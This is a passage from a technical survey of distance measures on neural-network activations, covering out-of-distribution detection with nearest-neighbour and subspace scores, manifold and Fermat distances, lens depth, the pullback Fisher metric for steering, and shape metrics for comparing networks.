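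However, the test can hardly distinguish between the two readings. Multiplying the input of a ReLU or absolute-value unit by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The sums in the output layer then grow or shrink together, apart from their constant terms, and the largest usually stays the largest whatever the units represent. A shift can more easily change which sum is largest. Oursland grants that he can't rule out the usual reading, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to test.

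His follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025), gave mixed results. He built networks whose output layer had to represent each digit by either a large value or a small one. With ReLU, the large-value version collapsed to 56.3% accuracy while the small-value version reached 96.5%, as his hypothesis predicts. With the absolute value instead of ReLU, the large-value version did better, at 96.0% compared with 92.3%. He attributes the ReLU collapse to output units that got stuck at zero, a known problem with ReLU that can be explained without a preference for distances. A new layer that explicitly computes a weighted distance from a learned point reached 97.6%, but because it was built to compute distances, its accuracy is not evidence that ordinary layers do the same.

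## Distance along a curved surface of past activations

Mahalanobis distance describes a cloud of activations by its centroid and its spread in each direction, which works poorly if the activations lie on a curve. For example, if they lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, their mean is the centre of the circle, where there are no activations. The variance is 0.5 in every direction, so every activation has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41, while the centre has a distance of 0. Under a Gaussian fit, the centre is therefore the most typical point. Collecting more data would not help, because the mean and covariance are already correct, and no ellipse they define can match a circle with an empty middle.

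Straight-line distance can also understate how far apart two activations are, as on the rolled-up sheet of paper. Opposite points on the circle are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the circle, and the straight line crosses a region that familiar inputs never reach. If activations lie on a curved surface, the distance from a new activation to the surface indicates how unfamiliar the input is, and distance along the surface indicates how much two familiar inputs differ. Whether real activations form such surfaces has to be tested, but a method that follows the shape of the data can handle both a round cloud and a circle, whereas a Gaussian fit fails on the circle.

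### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

The easiest way to follow the shape is to keep the reference activations instead of summarising them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps.

1. Compute the penultimate-layer activation of every training image, divide it by its length and store it.
2. Do the same for the new image, and measure its Euclidean distance to every stored activation.
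3. Take the *k*-th smallest of these distances, $r_k$, and flag the image as unfamiliar if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below.

The distance $r_k$ works as a rough estimate of density. If the *k* nearest of *n* stored activations lie within a ball of radius $r_k$ in *m* dimensions, the density around the new activation is about

$$\hat p\approx\frac{k}{n\,V_m\,r_k^{\,m}}$$

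where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A small $r_k$ means a high density, and the ranking doesn't depend on *m* as long as the dimension is the same everywhere. In the circle example, with 1,000 evenly spaced activations and $k=10$, a new point on the circle has an $r_k$ of about 0.03 and the centre has an $r_k$ of 1 (if we skip the division by length).

Sun and colleagues compared this score with Mahalanobis distance on ResNets trained in two ways. Standard training only rewards correct labels. Supervised contrastive training also pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. The table gives false-positive rates at a 95% true-positive rate, averaged over five unfamiliar data sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

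| Training data and method | Mahalanobis | *k*-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, standard | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to dropping the Gaussian assumption, and a statistical test rejected normality for the activations of each class. With standard training on CIFAR-10, however, Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets, including the house numbers (9.2% compared with 28.0%), and had a worse average only because it did very badly on the other two. On the ImageNet network with standard training, a score computed from the output layer alone had a slightly higher AUROC than the neighbour distance (0.862 compared with 0.844). So the neighbour distance seems to need a network whose training has already arranged the activations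 into compact groups.

Dividing activations by their length cut the false-positive rate on the contrastive ImageNet network from nearly 100% to 38.5%. Familiar images tend to produce longer activations than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Some of the advantage over Mahalanobis distance may come from this step, since Müller and Hein later found that it usually improves Mahalanobis distance too. In the circle example, though, dividing by length would move a point halfway between the centre and the circle onto the circle, making it look perfectly familiar.

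A large *k* can reverse the ranking. Once *k* exceeds a third of the points on the circle, each point's *k*-th neighbour is more than 1 away, so the empty centre, which is 1 away from every point, is rated as more familiar than the data. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and used validation to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Choosing *k* doesn't require examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector will meet, but it must be repeated for each data set.

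Storage is a less serious objection than it looks, because a small sample of the activations works almost as well as the full set. The ImageNet activations, about 1.3 million vectors of length 2,048, take up roughly 10 gigabytes, while a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix takes 17 megabytes. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the activations and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10, the false-positive rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Processing an image took 7.0 milliseconds with the sample and 10.5 with the full set, compared with 28.3 for Mahalanobis distance.

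### Distance from a fitted subspace

A curved surface may lie within a flat subspace that has far fewer dimensions than the activation vector. Checking whether a new activation leaves that subspace is cheap and requires no stored activations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, fit the subspace to the penultimate activations of an image classifier. They first move the origin to a point *o* chosen so that the output layer needs no constant terms. They then find the *D* perpendicular directions along which the training activations extend furthest from *o*, and call the space spanned by these directions the principal space. The residual of a new activation *h* is the part that the principal space can't account for:

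$$r(h)=RR^\top(h-o)$$

The columns of *R* are the remaining directions. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the length of the residual ignores variation inside the principal space and weights all directions outside it equally. It therefore detects departures in directions where past activations didn't vary at all, which a pseudo-inverse discards.

The predicted probabilities can't reliably reveal such departures. A classifier with 10 classes and activations of length 512 computes 10 weighted sums, called logits, so an activation can move in at least 502 perpendicular directions without changing any logit. An image's activation can therefore be far out in these directions while the image still gets a confident label.

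Wang and colleagues combine the two sources of information by treating the residual as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above". They multiply its length by a constant *c*, chosen so that the extra logit has the same average on training images as the largest real logit. The score is the probability of the extra class:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(h)=\frac{e^{c\lVert r(h)\rVert}}{e^{c\lVert r(h)\rVert}+\sum_i e^{\ell_i}}$$

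Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of class *i*. Suppose that the largest logit averages 10 on training images and the residual averages 2, so *c* is 5. An image with a largest logit of 12, negligible other logits and a residual of 2 gets a score of 0.12. If the residual is 4 instead, the score is 0.9997. The score has the form of a probability, but it isn't calibrated to outcomes, because *c* is chosen only to match averages.

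On BiT, a large image network trained on ImageNet, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.909 on four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the next-best method. The residual alone did worse on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Wang and colleagues explain that the residual contains no information about which class an image resembles, and that these photographs differ from the familiar classes only in fine detail.

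The number of dimensions to keep is somewhat arbitrary. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) gives the usual rule, which is to keep 1,000 dimensions for activations of length 2,048 or more, 512 for lengths from 768 to 2,047, and half the length for shorter ones. This rule ignores the intrinsic dimension of the data. A flat subspace also can't represent a hole in the data. If past activations lie on a circle, the best-fitting subspace is the whole plane that contains it, so the residual detects activations outside the plane but is zero at the circle's centre.

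### Shortest paths through a graph

To measure distance along the surface, we need paths that stay close to the data. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum et al., 2000) introduced the standard method, Isomap. It links each reference point to its *k* nearest neighbours, gives each link its Euclidean length, and finds the shortest route through the links between any two points. A chain of short, straight links can follow a bend. With 12 points evenly spaced around the circle, the route between opposite points has six links and a length of 3.11. With 100 points, it has 50 links and a length of 3.141, close to the true distance of 3.142.

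The method can handle a new activation by linking it to its nearest neighbours. The route to any reference point then includes the jump onto the surface and the distance along it.

The number of neighbours, $k$, matters even more here than for the neighbour distance. With 100 points on the circle and $k=2$, the graph is a ring and opposite points are 3.14 apart. With $k=50$, each point is linked to every point within a quarter turn, and the distance falls to 2.83. With $k=99$, every pair is linked directly, and the distance is the straight-line distance of 2. If $k$ is too small, unevenly spaced data can break into separate pieces. The mathematical guarantee for Isomap requires points dense enough for some value of $k$ to avoid both problems.

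A few false links can make many distances too short. If the reference points on the rolled-up sheet are further apart along the paper than the millimetre between turns, a point's nearest neighbour may be on the next turn. A link between the two can shorten any route that passes nearby. A sheet 100 centimetres long and 10 wide needs on the order of 100,000 points for a spacing of one millimetre. Noise makes false links more likely by placing points in the gaps between turns.

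One solution is to find and remove the false links, or shortcuts. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) reports that deleting the longest links does not reliably separate shortcuts from good links. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2024) instead uses the surroundings of each link. Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares the length of a link with the average distance needed to match up the neighbours of its two ends. The curvature is high within a well-sampled patch, where the two neighbourhoods overlap, and strongly negative across a shortcut, where the neighbours can reach each other only through the link itself. Some good links also have strongly negative curvature, so the method sets all the suspicious links aside, measures the shortest remaining route between the two ends of each, and deletes the link only if that route is long. *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* found that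 a different curvature measure misclassified fewer links when used without this second check. Both methods assume that there is a manifold to recover, so they don't help if the activations don't form one.

### The Fermat distance

In an Isomap graph, a link through an empty region costs the same as a chain of links of equal total length through a crowded one. The Fermat distance makes the long link more expensive. Groisman and colleagues (2018), in *Nonhomogeneous Euclidean first-passage percolation and distance learning*, raise each step length to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and minimise the sum over all paths through the reference points:

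$$D_\alpha(x,y)=\min_{q_1=x,\;\dots,\;q_K=y}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\lVert q_{i+1}-q_i\rVert^{\alpha}$$

With a power of 2, one jump of length 4 adds 16 to a path's total, while four steps of length 1 add only 4. The paths with the smallest totals therefore keep to dense regions, where short steps are available, even if the route is longer. With a power of 1, no detour has a smaller total than the direct jump, so the formula gives ordinary Euclidean distance.

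Groisman and colleagues proved that, after rescaling, this quantity approaches a fixed limit as the number of points grows. If the data have density *f* on a manifold of dimension *d*, the limit is proportional to

$$\min_\gamma\int_\gamma f^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha-1}{d}$$

over all paths $\gamma$ between the two points. With $\beta=1$, travelling through a region with a tenth of the density costs ten times as much per unit of length. The name comes from Fermat's principle in optics, according to which light takes the quickest path through materials that slow it by different amounts.

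Penalising long steps discourages shortcuts without a separate pruning stage, but the power has to be high enough. Suppose points on the rolled-up sheet lie 0.1 millimetres apart. The 10-centimetre route along the sheet takes 1,000 steps, and the shortcut is a single jump of 1 millimetre. With a power of 2, the penalised length is 10 for the route along the sheet and 1 for the shortcut, so the shortcut is still shorter. The two lengths are equal with a power of 3, and with a power of 4 the route along the sheet is a tenth as long as the shortcut. The penalty also helps with noise. *Intrinsic persistent homology via density-based metric learning* (2020) notes that Isomap is sensitive to noisy points, while the Fermat distance moves points in sparse regions far away from the rest, more strongly as the power rises.

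Researchers disagree somewhat about how many samples the method needs. Gallo, Jonckheere and Wences (2026), in *Fermat costs and path-dependent first-passage percolation*, cite earlier work to support the view that sample estimates do well in practice. Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, object that none of the earlier studies compared the estimates with true distances. They made this comparison on five two-dimensional distributions with known densities, and found that the estimated paths improved extremely slowly with more samples, even for a simple Gaussian. When they used the true density in the graph, the paths converged quickly. They attribute the slow convergence to using the gaps between neighbours to estimate density. The two views may be compatible, because grouping points correctly doesn't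 require accurate distances between them.

More dimensions make the problem harder. Sorrenson and colleagues extended the Gaussian to 25 dimensions with 200,000 samples, and every graph-based estimate deteriorated rapidly, including those that used the true density. Hardly any samples lie close to the true shortest path, so the route through the graph becomes jagged. The definition of the distance also causes a problem. Typical points of a 25-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about 5 from the centre, where the density is some 270,000 times lower than at the centre. With $\beta=1$, the shortest path between two typical points bends towards the centre, where there are almost no samples. This resembles the fault in the Gaussian fit to a circle. Sorrenson and colleagues recommend $\beta=1/d$, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. They also replace the neighbour-based density with one learned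 by a neural network, and smooth the path using a learned estimate of how the density changes. This kept the paths accurate up to 25 dimensions, but they say real data remain a challenge.

Taupin and Chazal (2025), in *Fermat Distance-to-Measure*, address the same weakness differently, by replacing the density at each point of the path with the average distance to the nearest fraction of the data, such as the nearest 1%. This average is closely related to the *k*-th-neighbour distance. A thin strand of points containing less than that fraction has little influence, so a few stray activations can't create a shortcut. The error of their estimate shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the vectors' dimension, though it does depend on how regularly the data are spread.

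### Lens depth

A distance between two activations isn't yet a measure of certainty about one of them. Lens depth turns distances into a score for how central a point is. Draw two reference points at random, and ask whether the new point is at least as close to both of them as they are to each other. Lens depth is the share of pairs for which the answer is yes:

$$\mathrm{LD}(x)=P\big(\max\{D(x,X_1),\,D(x,X_2)\}\le D(X_1,X_2)\big)$$

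On a line, the depth of *x* is the share of pairs of reference points with one point on each side of *x*. For reference points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the depth is 4/6 at 1.5, 3/6 at 2.5 and 0 at 5.

The result depends on the distance *D*. With Euclidean distance, the centre of the circle is 1 away from every point on it, and two random points on the circle are at least 1 apart two-thirds of the time, so the centre has a depth of 2/3. Points on the circle have a depth of only 1/3. With the Fermat distance, using a power of 2 and 100 reference points, no two reference points are more than 0.2 apart, but the centre is at least 1 away from all of them. The centre's depth therefore falls to 0, while the depth of points on the circle stays at about 1/3.

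Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this combination to the penultimate activations of image classifiers. They had to change the Fermat distance first. The usual version moves a new point to its nearest reference point at no cost, so an activation a million units away would have the same depth as that reference point. Their version adds the cost of the jump:

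$$D(x,y)=\min_q\big\{\lVert x-q\rVert^\alpha+D_\alpha(q,y)\big\}$$

As in the class-wise Mahalanobis score, they compute a depth for each class separately, then take the largest. They use a power of 7 throughout, though results on a spiral of artificial points hardly changed for powers from 3 to 15.

The table compares their AUROC with that of the class-wise Mahalanobis score on the same kind of network. The familiar datasets are FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For the last two rows, they trained a network on nine of the ten classes and used the tenth as the unfamiliar data.

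| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Lens depth | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.971 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.936 | 0.914 |
| MNIST, held-out digit | 0.969 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10, held-out class | 0.806 | 0.759 |

The gap is widest for held-out classes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an ellipse is good enough when unfamiliar activations lie far outside it, and that the exact boundary matters only when they lie close to it. The advantage is less consistent on a larger network, a Wide ResNet trained with a constraint that keeps activations from changing too sharply with the input. On that network, published figures for a Gaussian score were higher than those for the surface distance on the house numbers (0.979 compared with 0.939) and lower on Tiny ImageNet (0.911 compared with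 0.926). With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the two scores tied at 0.831. The comparison tables leave out the *k*-th-neighbour distance, so they show that dropping the Gaussian assumption can help, but not that measuring distance along the surface adds anything to looking at the nearest neighbours.

The main limitation is the amount of computation required. For *C* classes with *N* reference points each, scoring one activation takes on the order of $CN^2$ operations, because it involves every pair of points within each class. FashionMNIST has 6,000 training images per class, or about 180 million pairs across its ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce each class to between 500 and 1,500 points, usually the centroids of small clusters. On FashionMNIST, 500 centroids gave a higher AUROC than 1,500 randomly chosen images (0.954 compared with 0.944). Nguyen and colleagues also narrowed the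 penultimate layer of several networks from 256 to 25 dimensions without reducing accuracy, but these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

Lens depth measures how familiar an input is. When Nguyen and colleagues discarded the CIFAR-10 test images with the lowest depth, accuracy on the remaining images rose, so depth is somewhat related to correctness. But they point out that if two classes overlap, an activation in the overlap can lie deep within both. The network can't separate the classes there even with plenty of data, so entropy is the better measure.

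### Local intrinsic dimension

The distances to the nearest neighbours also contain information about the shape of the data around a point. On a manifold of dimension *m*, the number of points within a small radius grows as the radius to the power *m*. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a plane. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel used this in 2004 to derive an estimator from the distances $T_1\le T_2\le\dots\le T_k$ to the *k* nearest neighbours:

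$$\hat m_k=\frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1)+\log(T_k/T_2)+\dots+\log(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are $\log 4=1.386$, $\log 2=0.693$ and $\log\tfrac43=0.288$. Their sum is 2.367, so the estimate is $3/2.367\approx1.27$. We would expect evenly growing distances on a line, where the true dimension is 1. If the distances grow as square roots instead (1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2), as on a plane, every logarithm halves and the estimate doubles to 2.53. Four neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, because the standard error is around 100% of the true dimension, compared with about 10% for a hundred neighbours.

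A high local dimension can be a warning sign because it often means that a point is off the surface. For the point with neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one side of it along a line, the estimate is 1.27. If the point moves 10 units off the line, the distances become 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, which are almost equal, and the estimate rises to about 19. At the centre of the circle, all the distances are exactly equal, so the estimate is infinite.

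The formula for local dimension uses only ratios of neighbour distances, so multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the result unchanged. This makes local dimension easier to compare between layers and models than the distances themselves, but it also means the estimate can't distinguish a point far off the surface from one slightly off a much denser surface. A familiar region in which inputs vary in many independent ways will also have a high local dimension, so a high value is suspicious only relative to what is normal for that kind of input.

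## Distance measured by change in the model's output

Under an output-based distance, a step from one activation to another is longer the more it changes the model's predicted probabilities. Distances scaled by past activations, or measured along the surface on which past activations lie, don't account for what the later layers do with an activation. By those measures, two activations can be far apart and lead to the same prediction, or close together and lead to different ones.

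### The choice of coordinates

The main argument for this view is that Euclidean distance between activations depends partly on the scale of each coordinate, which is arbitrary. For example, if three activations are at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), the one at (3, 0) is closer to the origin than the one at (0, 4). If the network is changed to halve the second coordinate of every activation and double it again at the start of the next layer, it still computes the same function. But the third activation is now at (0, 2), which is closer to the origin than (3, 0).

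*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that we can multiply any hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix *A* and undo this in the next layer without changing a prediction, just as we can for a classifier's penultimate layer. This generally changes even the relative sizes of Euclidean distances between activations, unless *A* only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them, so the model's behaviour cannot determine those relative sizes.

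We can describe a network in different coordinates, but a trained network comes with one particular set. In a transformer, normalisation steps rescale each vector according to its size, so stretching one axis would change the model unless we also rewrote those steps. Training may also favour some coordinates for good reasons. Mahalanobis distance already stays the same under linear changes of coordinates, so the argument counts more against Euclidean distance than in favour of an output-based one. However, an output-based distance stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including one that bends the axes. It also needs no reference activations or assumptions about how they are distributed.

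### Deriving the pullback Fisher metric

To measure how much a prediction changes, we need a way to compare two lists of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual choice:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

Here $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of token *a* before and after the change. The divergence is 0 when the two lists are the same and positive otherwise.

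Let *h* be an activation at some layer and $h_L$ the final activation that the remaining layers compute from it. The Jacobian *J* is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which coordinate *i* of $h_L$ changes as coordinate *j* of *h* changes. A small change $\delta$ in *h* therefore changes $h_L$ by about $J\delta$.

The output layer has a row of weights $w_a$ for each token and computes the logit $w_a^\top h_L+b_a$. Write *A* for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so that $\log p_a=w_a^\top h_L+b_a-A(h_L)$. If the final activation moves by $\Delta$, substituting this into the divergence gives

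$$\mathrm{KL}=A(h_L+\Delta)-A(h_L)-\bar w^\top\Delta,\qquad \bar w=\sum_a p_a w_a$$

The gradient of *A* is $\bar w$, so the terms proportional to $\Delta$ cancel. This has to happen, because the divergence is zero when there is no step and cannot be negative, so it must be flat there. The leading term that remains is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta,\qquad H=\sum_a p_a(w_a-\bar w)(w_a-\bar w)^\top$$

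*H* is the output Fisher matrix, the covariance of the weight rows when we draw tokens with the model's own probabilities. Replacing $\Delta$ with $J\delta$ carries the measure back to the earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top HJ$$

*G* is the pullback Fisher metric. If we change coordinates by a matrix *A*, the step $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$ and the metric becomes $A^{-\top}GA^{-1}$, so the value of $\delta^\top G\delta$ stays the same.

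Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them probability *p*. For a change *s* in the difference between their logits, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,s^2$$

At $p=0.5$, a change of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125. At $p=0.99$, the same change gives about 0.00005, which is 25 times smaller.

The Jacobian can enlarge or shrink such a change. If the logit difference equals the first coordinate of the final activation, and the layers in between triple that coordinate, a step of 0.1 along it at the earlier layer changes the logit difference by 0.3. At $p=0.5$ the divergence is 0.011, nine times as large as before. No step along the second coordinate changes the output, so *G* gives every such step a length of zero.

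For two predictions that differ by more than a small step, we can add up the lengths of many small steps along the shortest path between them. This gives the Fisher–Rao distance, which has a simple formula:

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_a\sqrt{p_a q_a}$$

It runs from 0 for identical predictions to $\pi$, about 3.14, for predictions with no token in common.

Other ways of comparing probabilities would give other metrics, but Picozzi cites a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov that singles out the Fisher–Rao metric. Suppose a token has two spellings, and a coin toss independent of the input decides between them. Listing the spellings separately adds no information, so it should not change any distance. If the token's probability $p$ changes by $\varepsilon$, its contribution to the squared Euclidean distance between the probability lists is $\varepsilon^2$ before the split and $\varepsilon^2/2$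 after it. Its contribution to the squared Fisher–Rao length is $\varepsilon^2/p$ both before and after. Chentsov proved that the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one, up to an overall scale, that stays the same under all such splits.

### Predicted and measured output change

Picozzi tested the quadratic formula on 11 language models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He computed *G* at a quarter, half and three-quarters of each model's depth. He then added a small step to an activation, ran the rest of the model and measured the actual divergence. Over 99 tests, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula must hold for small enough steps, so the results mainly confirm that the calculation is correct and that steps of a usable size are small enough for the formula to apply.

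A harder test is whether *G* predicts which features of an activation matter. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a few active features, each with its own direction. In Pythia-410M, Picozzi removed one active feature at a time, 303 times in all. The change in output predicted from *G* had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured change. This is clearly better than ranking by how strongly each feature was active, which uses no information about the output but still gave a fairly good correlation of 0.896.

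The difference is larger when we can choose the direction of the step, as in steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Suppose we want to raise some quantity, such as the log-odds of a true statement over a false one, while disturbing the output as little as possible. If *q* is the gradient of that quantity, the best small step points along $G^{-1}q$. Under Euclidean distance, it would point along *q*. For example, let *G* weight two directions by 1 and 0.01, and let the quantity rise equally fast along both. To raise it by 1, the Euclidean step moves 0.5 along each direction and causes a divergence of 0.126. The step along $G^{-1}q$ moves almost entirely in the second direction and causes a divergence of 0.005, about 25 times less.

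In the same 11 models, Euclidean steps disturbed the rest of the output about 12 times as much as steps based on *G* at a quarter of the models' depth, and about 7 times as much at three-quarters. Picozzi predicted this ratio from *G*. The measured ratio averaged 92% of the predicted one for the smallest steps and 76% for steps ten times as large.

In the two-token case, the quadratic formula can be inaccurate for large steps, especially when the model is confident. At $p=0.99$, it gives a divergence of 0.12 when the logit difference changes by 5 in either direction. The true divergence is 0.86 if the difference falls and 0.04 if it rises. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) guards against such errors by assuming that every token has a positive probability, and by keeping all probabilities above a fixed floor when the analysis involves probabilities close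 to zero.

### How far the metric departs from Euclidean distance

If *G* were a multiple of the identity matrix, measuring output change would rank steps exactly as Euclidean distance does. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far *G* is from such a multiple in GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. It finds the multiple of the identity closest to *G* and divides the size of the difference between the two by the size of *G*. A result of 0 means the metric is Euclidean, and a result near 1 means a few directions have nearly all the weight.

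They also computed an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. It would be 768 if every direction had equal weight and 1 if a single direction had all the weight. The figures below are medians over 100 contexts per layer.

| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions | Deviation from Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 0.996 |
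| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 0.994 |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 0.978 |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 0.980 |

The deviation approaches 1 quickly, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. A metric that weighted a tenth of the directions equally and ignored the rest would score 0.95. The effective rank is easier to interpret, and it implies that at layer 3 a prediction responds mainly to a couple of dozen of the 768 directions. The comparison is only with Euclidean distance, so it doesn't show how closely *G* resembles the metric behind Mahalanobis distance.

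The choice of contexts probably lowers the effective rank. Wang and colleagues were studying verb forms, such as "run" and "runs", and kept only contexts in which the three most probable next tokens were all relevant verb forms with a combined probability of at least 0.7. Fewer than 1% of the text sequences they scanned met this condition. *H* is a covariance over likely tokens, so when a prediction is concentrated on three tokens, much of *H*'s weight is in two directions. But Picozzi also found considerable concentration on ordinary text, where the five leading directions of *H* had 55% of the total weight across six models.

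Calculating *G* exactly for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B would have taken too much compute, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with 50 directions. They found median effective ranks between 3 and 6 within those directions. These ranks are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 Small, because the approximation cannot give a rank above 50. Wang and colleagues also could not calculate the deviation from Euclidean distance, which requires the full set of eigenvalues.

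Wang and colleagues' steering results show a smaller benefit than Picozzi's. They changed the probability of a verb form by as much as 0.9, and compared steps that used *G* with similar steps that didn't. Leaving *G* out raised the unwanted change in other tokens by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, and by 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B at early and middle layers. About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The larger changes in verb-form probability probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues' method also differed in fixing how much of each step had to point along *q*, which limited how far *G* could redirect the step.

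The low effective rank also explains why Euclidean methods often work fairly well. Wang and colleagues prove that if a step differs from the best one by an error *e* and achieves the same target change, it adds $\tfrac12e^\top Ge$ to the overall change in the model's output. An error in a direction that *G* gives almost no weight therefore adds almost nothing, even if the two steps point in quite different directions.

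### Comparing networks after the best alignment

Another answer to coordinate freedom is to compare whole sets of activations after lining them up as well as possible. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, run the same *m* inputs through two networks and put each network's activations in a matrix with one row per input. If the networks have different widths, they first bring the matrices to a common width. The distance between the networks is

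$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T\in\mathcal G}\lVert X-YT\rVert$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of changes that should not count as differences. The strictest useful choice allows only reordering of the neurons, since their order is arbitrary. A looser one allows any rotation or reflection, after moving both sets of activations to a common centre.

For example, suppose one network has activations at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another has them at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0). Comparing the matrices directly gives a distance of 7.1. A quarter turn maps one set exactly onto the other, so their rotation-invariant distance is 0.

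Williams and colleagues also remove stretching by whitening both sets before rotating them. They allow partial whitening too, which lies between invariance to rotation and invariance to any linear change, much as a shrunken covariance lies between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance. Full whitening needs many inputs. A linear change and a shift can make any three points in a plane that don't lie on a line match any other three such points, so three inputs that give such points can't reveal a difference between two networks with two-dimensional activations. With activations of length 4,096, the same problem arises for up to 4,097 inputs in general position. The rotation-invariant distance can also need a lot of data. For one pair of convolutional layers, it was still rising when Williams and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

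They require their distances to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Several popular similarity scores for networks violate it. Squared distance does too. If A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from A to C is 4, while those from A to B and from B to C add up to only 2. When a clustering method groups A with B and B with C because they are close, the triangle inequality guarantees that A and C are not too far apart.

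In networks with random components, one input can produce a different activation each time. Averaging the activations loses information, because whether we can tell two inputs apart depends on how much their noise overlaps as well as on the distance between their means. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*, therefore extend shape metrics to compare a distribution of activations for each input. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians with a single coordinate, it is

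$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$$

If two networks respond to an image with the same mean but with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the distance between their means is 0, but the distance between their distributions is 2. KL divergence would be a poor choice here because it goes to infinity as the noise disappears, unless the means are equal.

Duong and colleagues tested their method on 99 artificial networks that had the same mean responses but noise of different sizes and correlations, and they rotated each network's activations at random. The full distance, which uses both means and noise, recovered the arrangement of the networks. A distance based only on means could not, and one based only on noise failed because a 90-degree rotation can make a positive correlation look like a negative one. They also offer an alternative, the energy distance, which doesn't assume Gaussian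 noise and is easier to estimate from samples in many dimensions.

Shape metrics can test whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way, but they give one number for a pair of networks. They don't measure how certain either network is about a particular input. Most language models also have no internal noise when run normally.

Picozzi avoids alignment by comparing outputs. For a fixed set of contexts, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distance between every pair of a model's next-token predictions. He then checked whether two models rank the pairs of contexts in the same order from near to far. This works even if the models have different vocabularies. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent designs, the mean rank correlation was 0.88 on 200 passages of natural text. Cosine distances between middle-layer activations gave 0.62,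 and those between last-layer activations gave 0.61.

The higher agreement between outputs is partly an expected result of training. All these models learn to predict text, so good models should make similar predictions, but nothing directly rewards them for having similar activations. Picozzi's experiment with artificial languages supports this explanation. Three kinds of network trained on the same language had nearly identical output geometry. When he trained the same kind of network on two different languages, more than 99% of the built-in difference between the languages appeared in the outputs.

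The 0.88 figure is for distances between predictions, so it doesn't test *G* at any internal layer. The 0.62 figure is also evidence against treating activation coordinates as arbitrary. Independent networks could in principle end up with very different coordinates, but in practice training gives them partly similar ones.

### Output change and the three meanings of certainty

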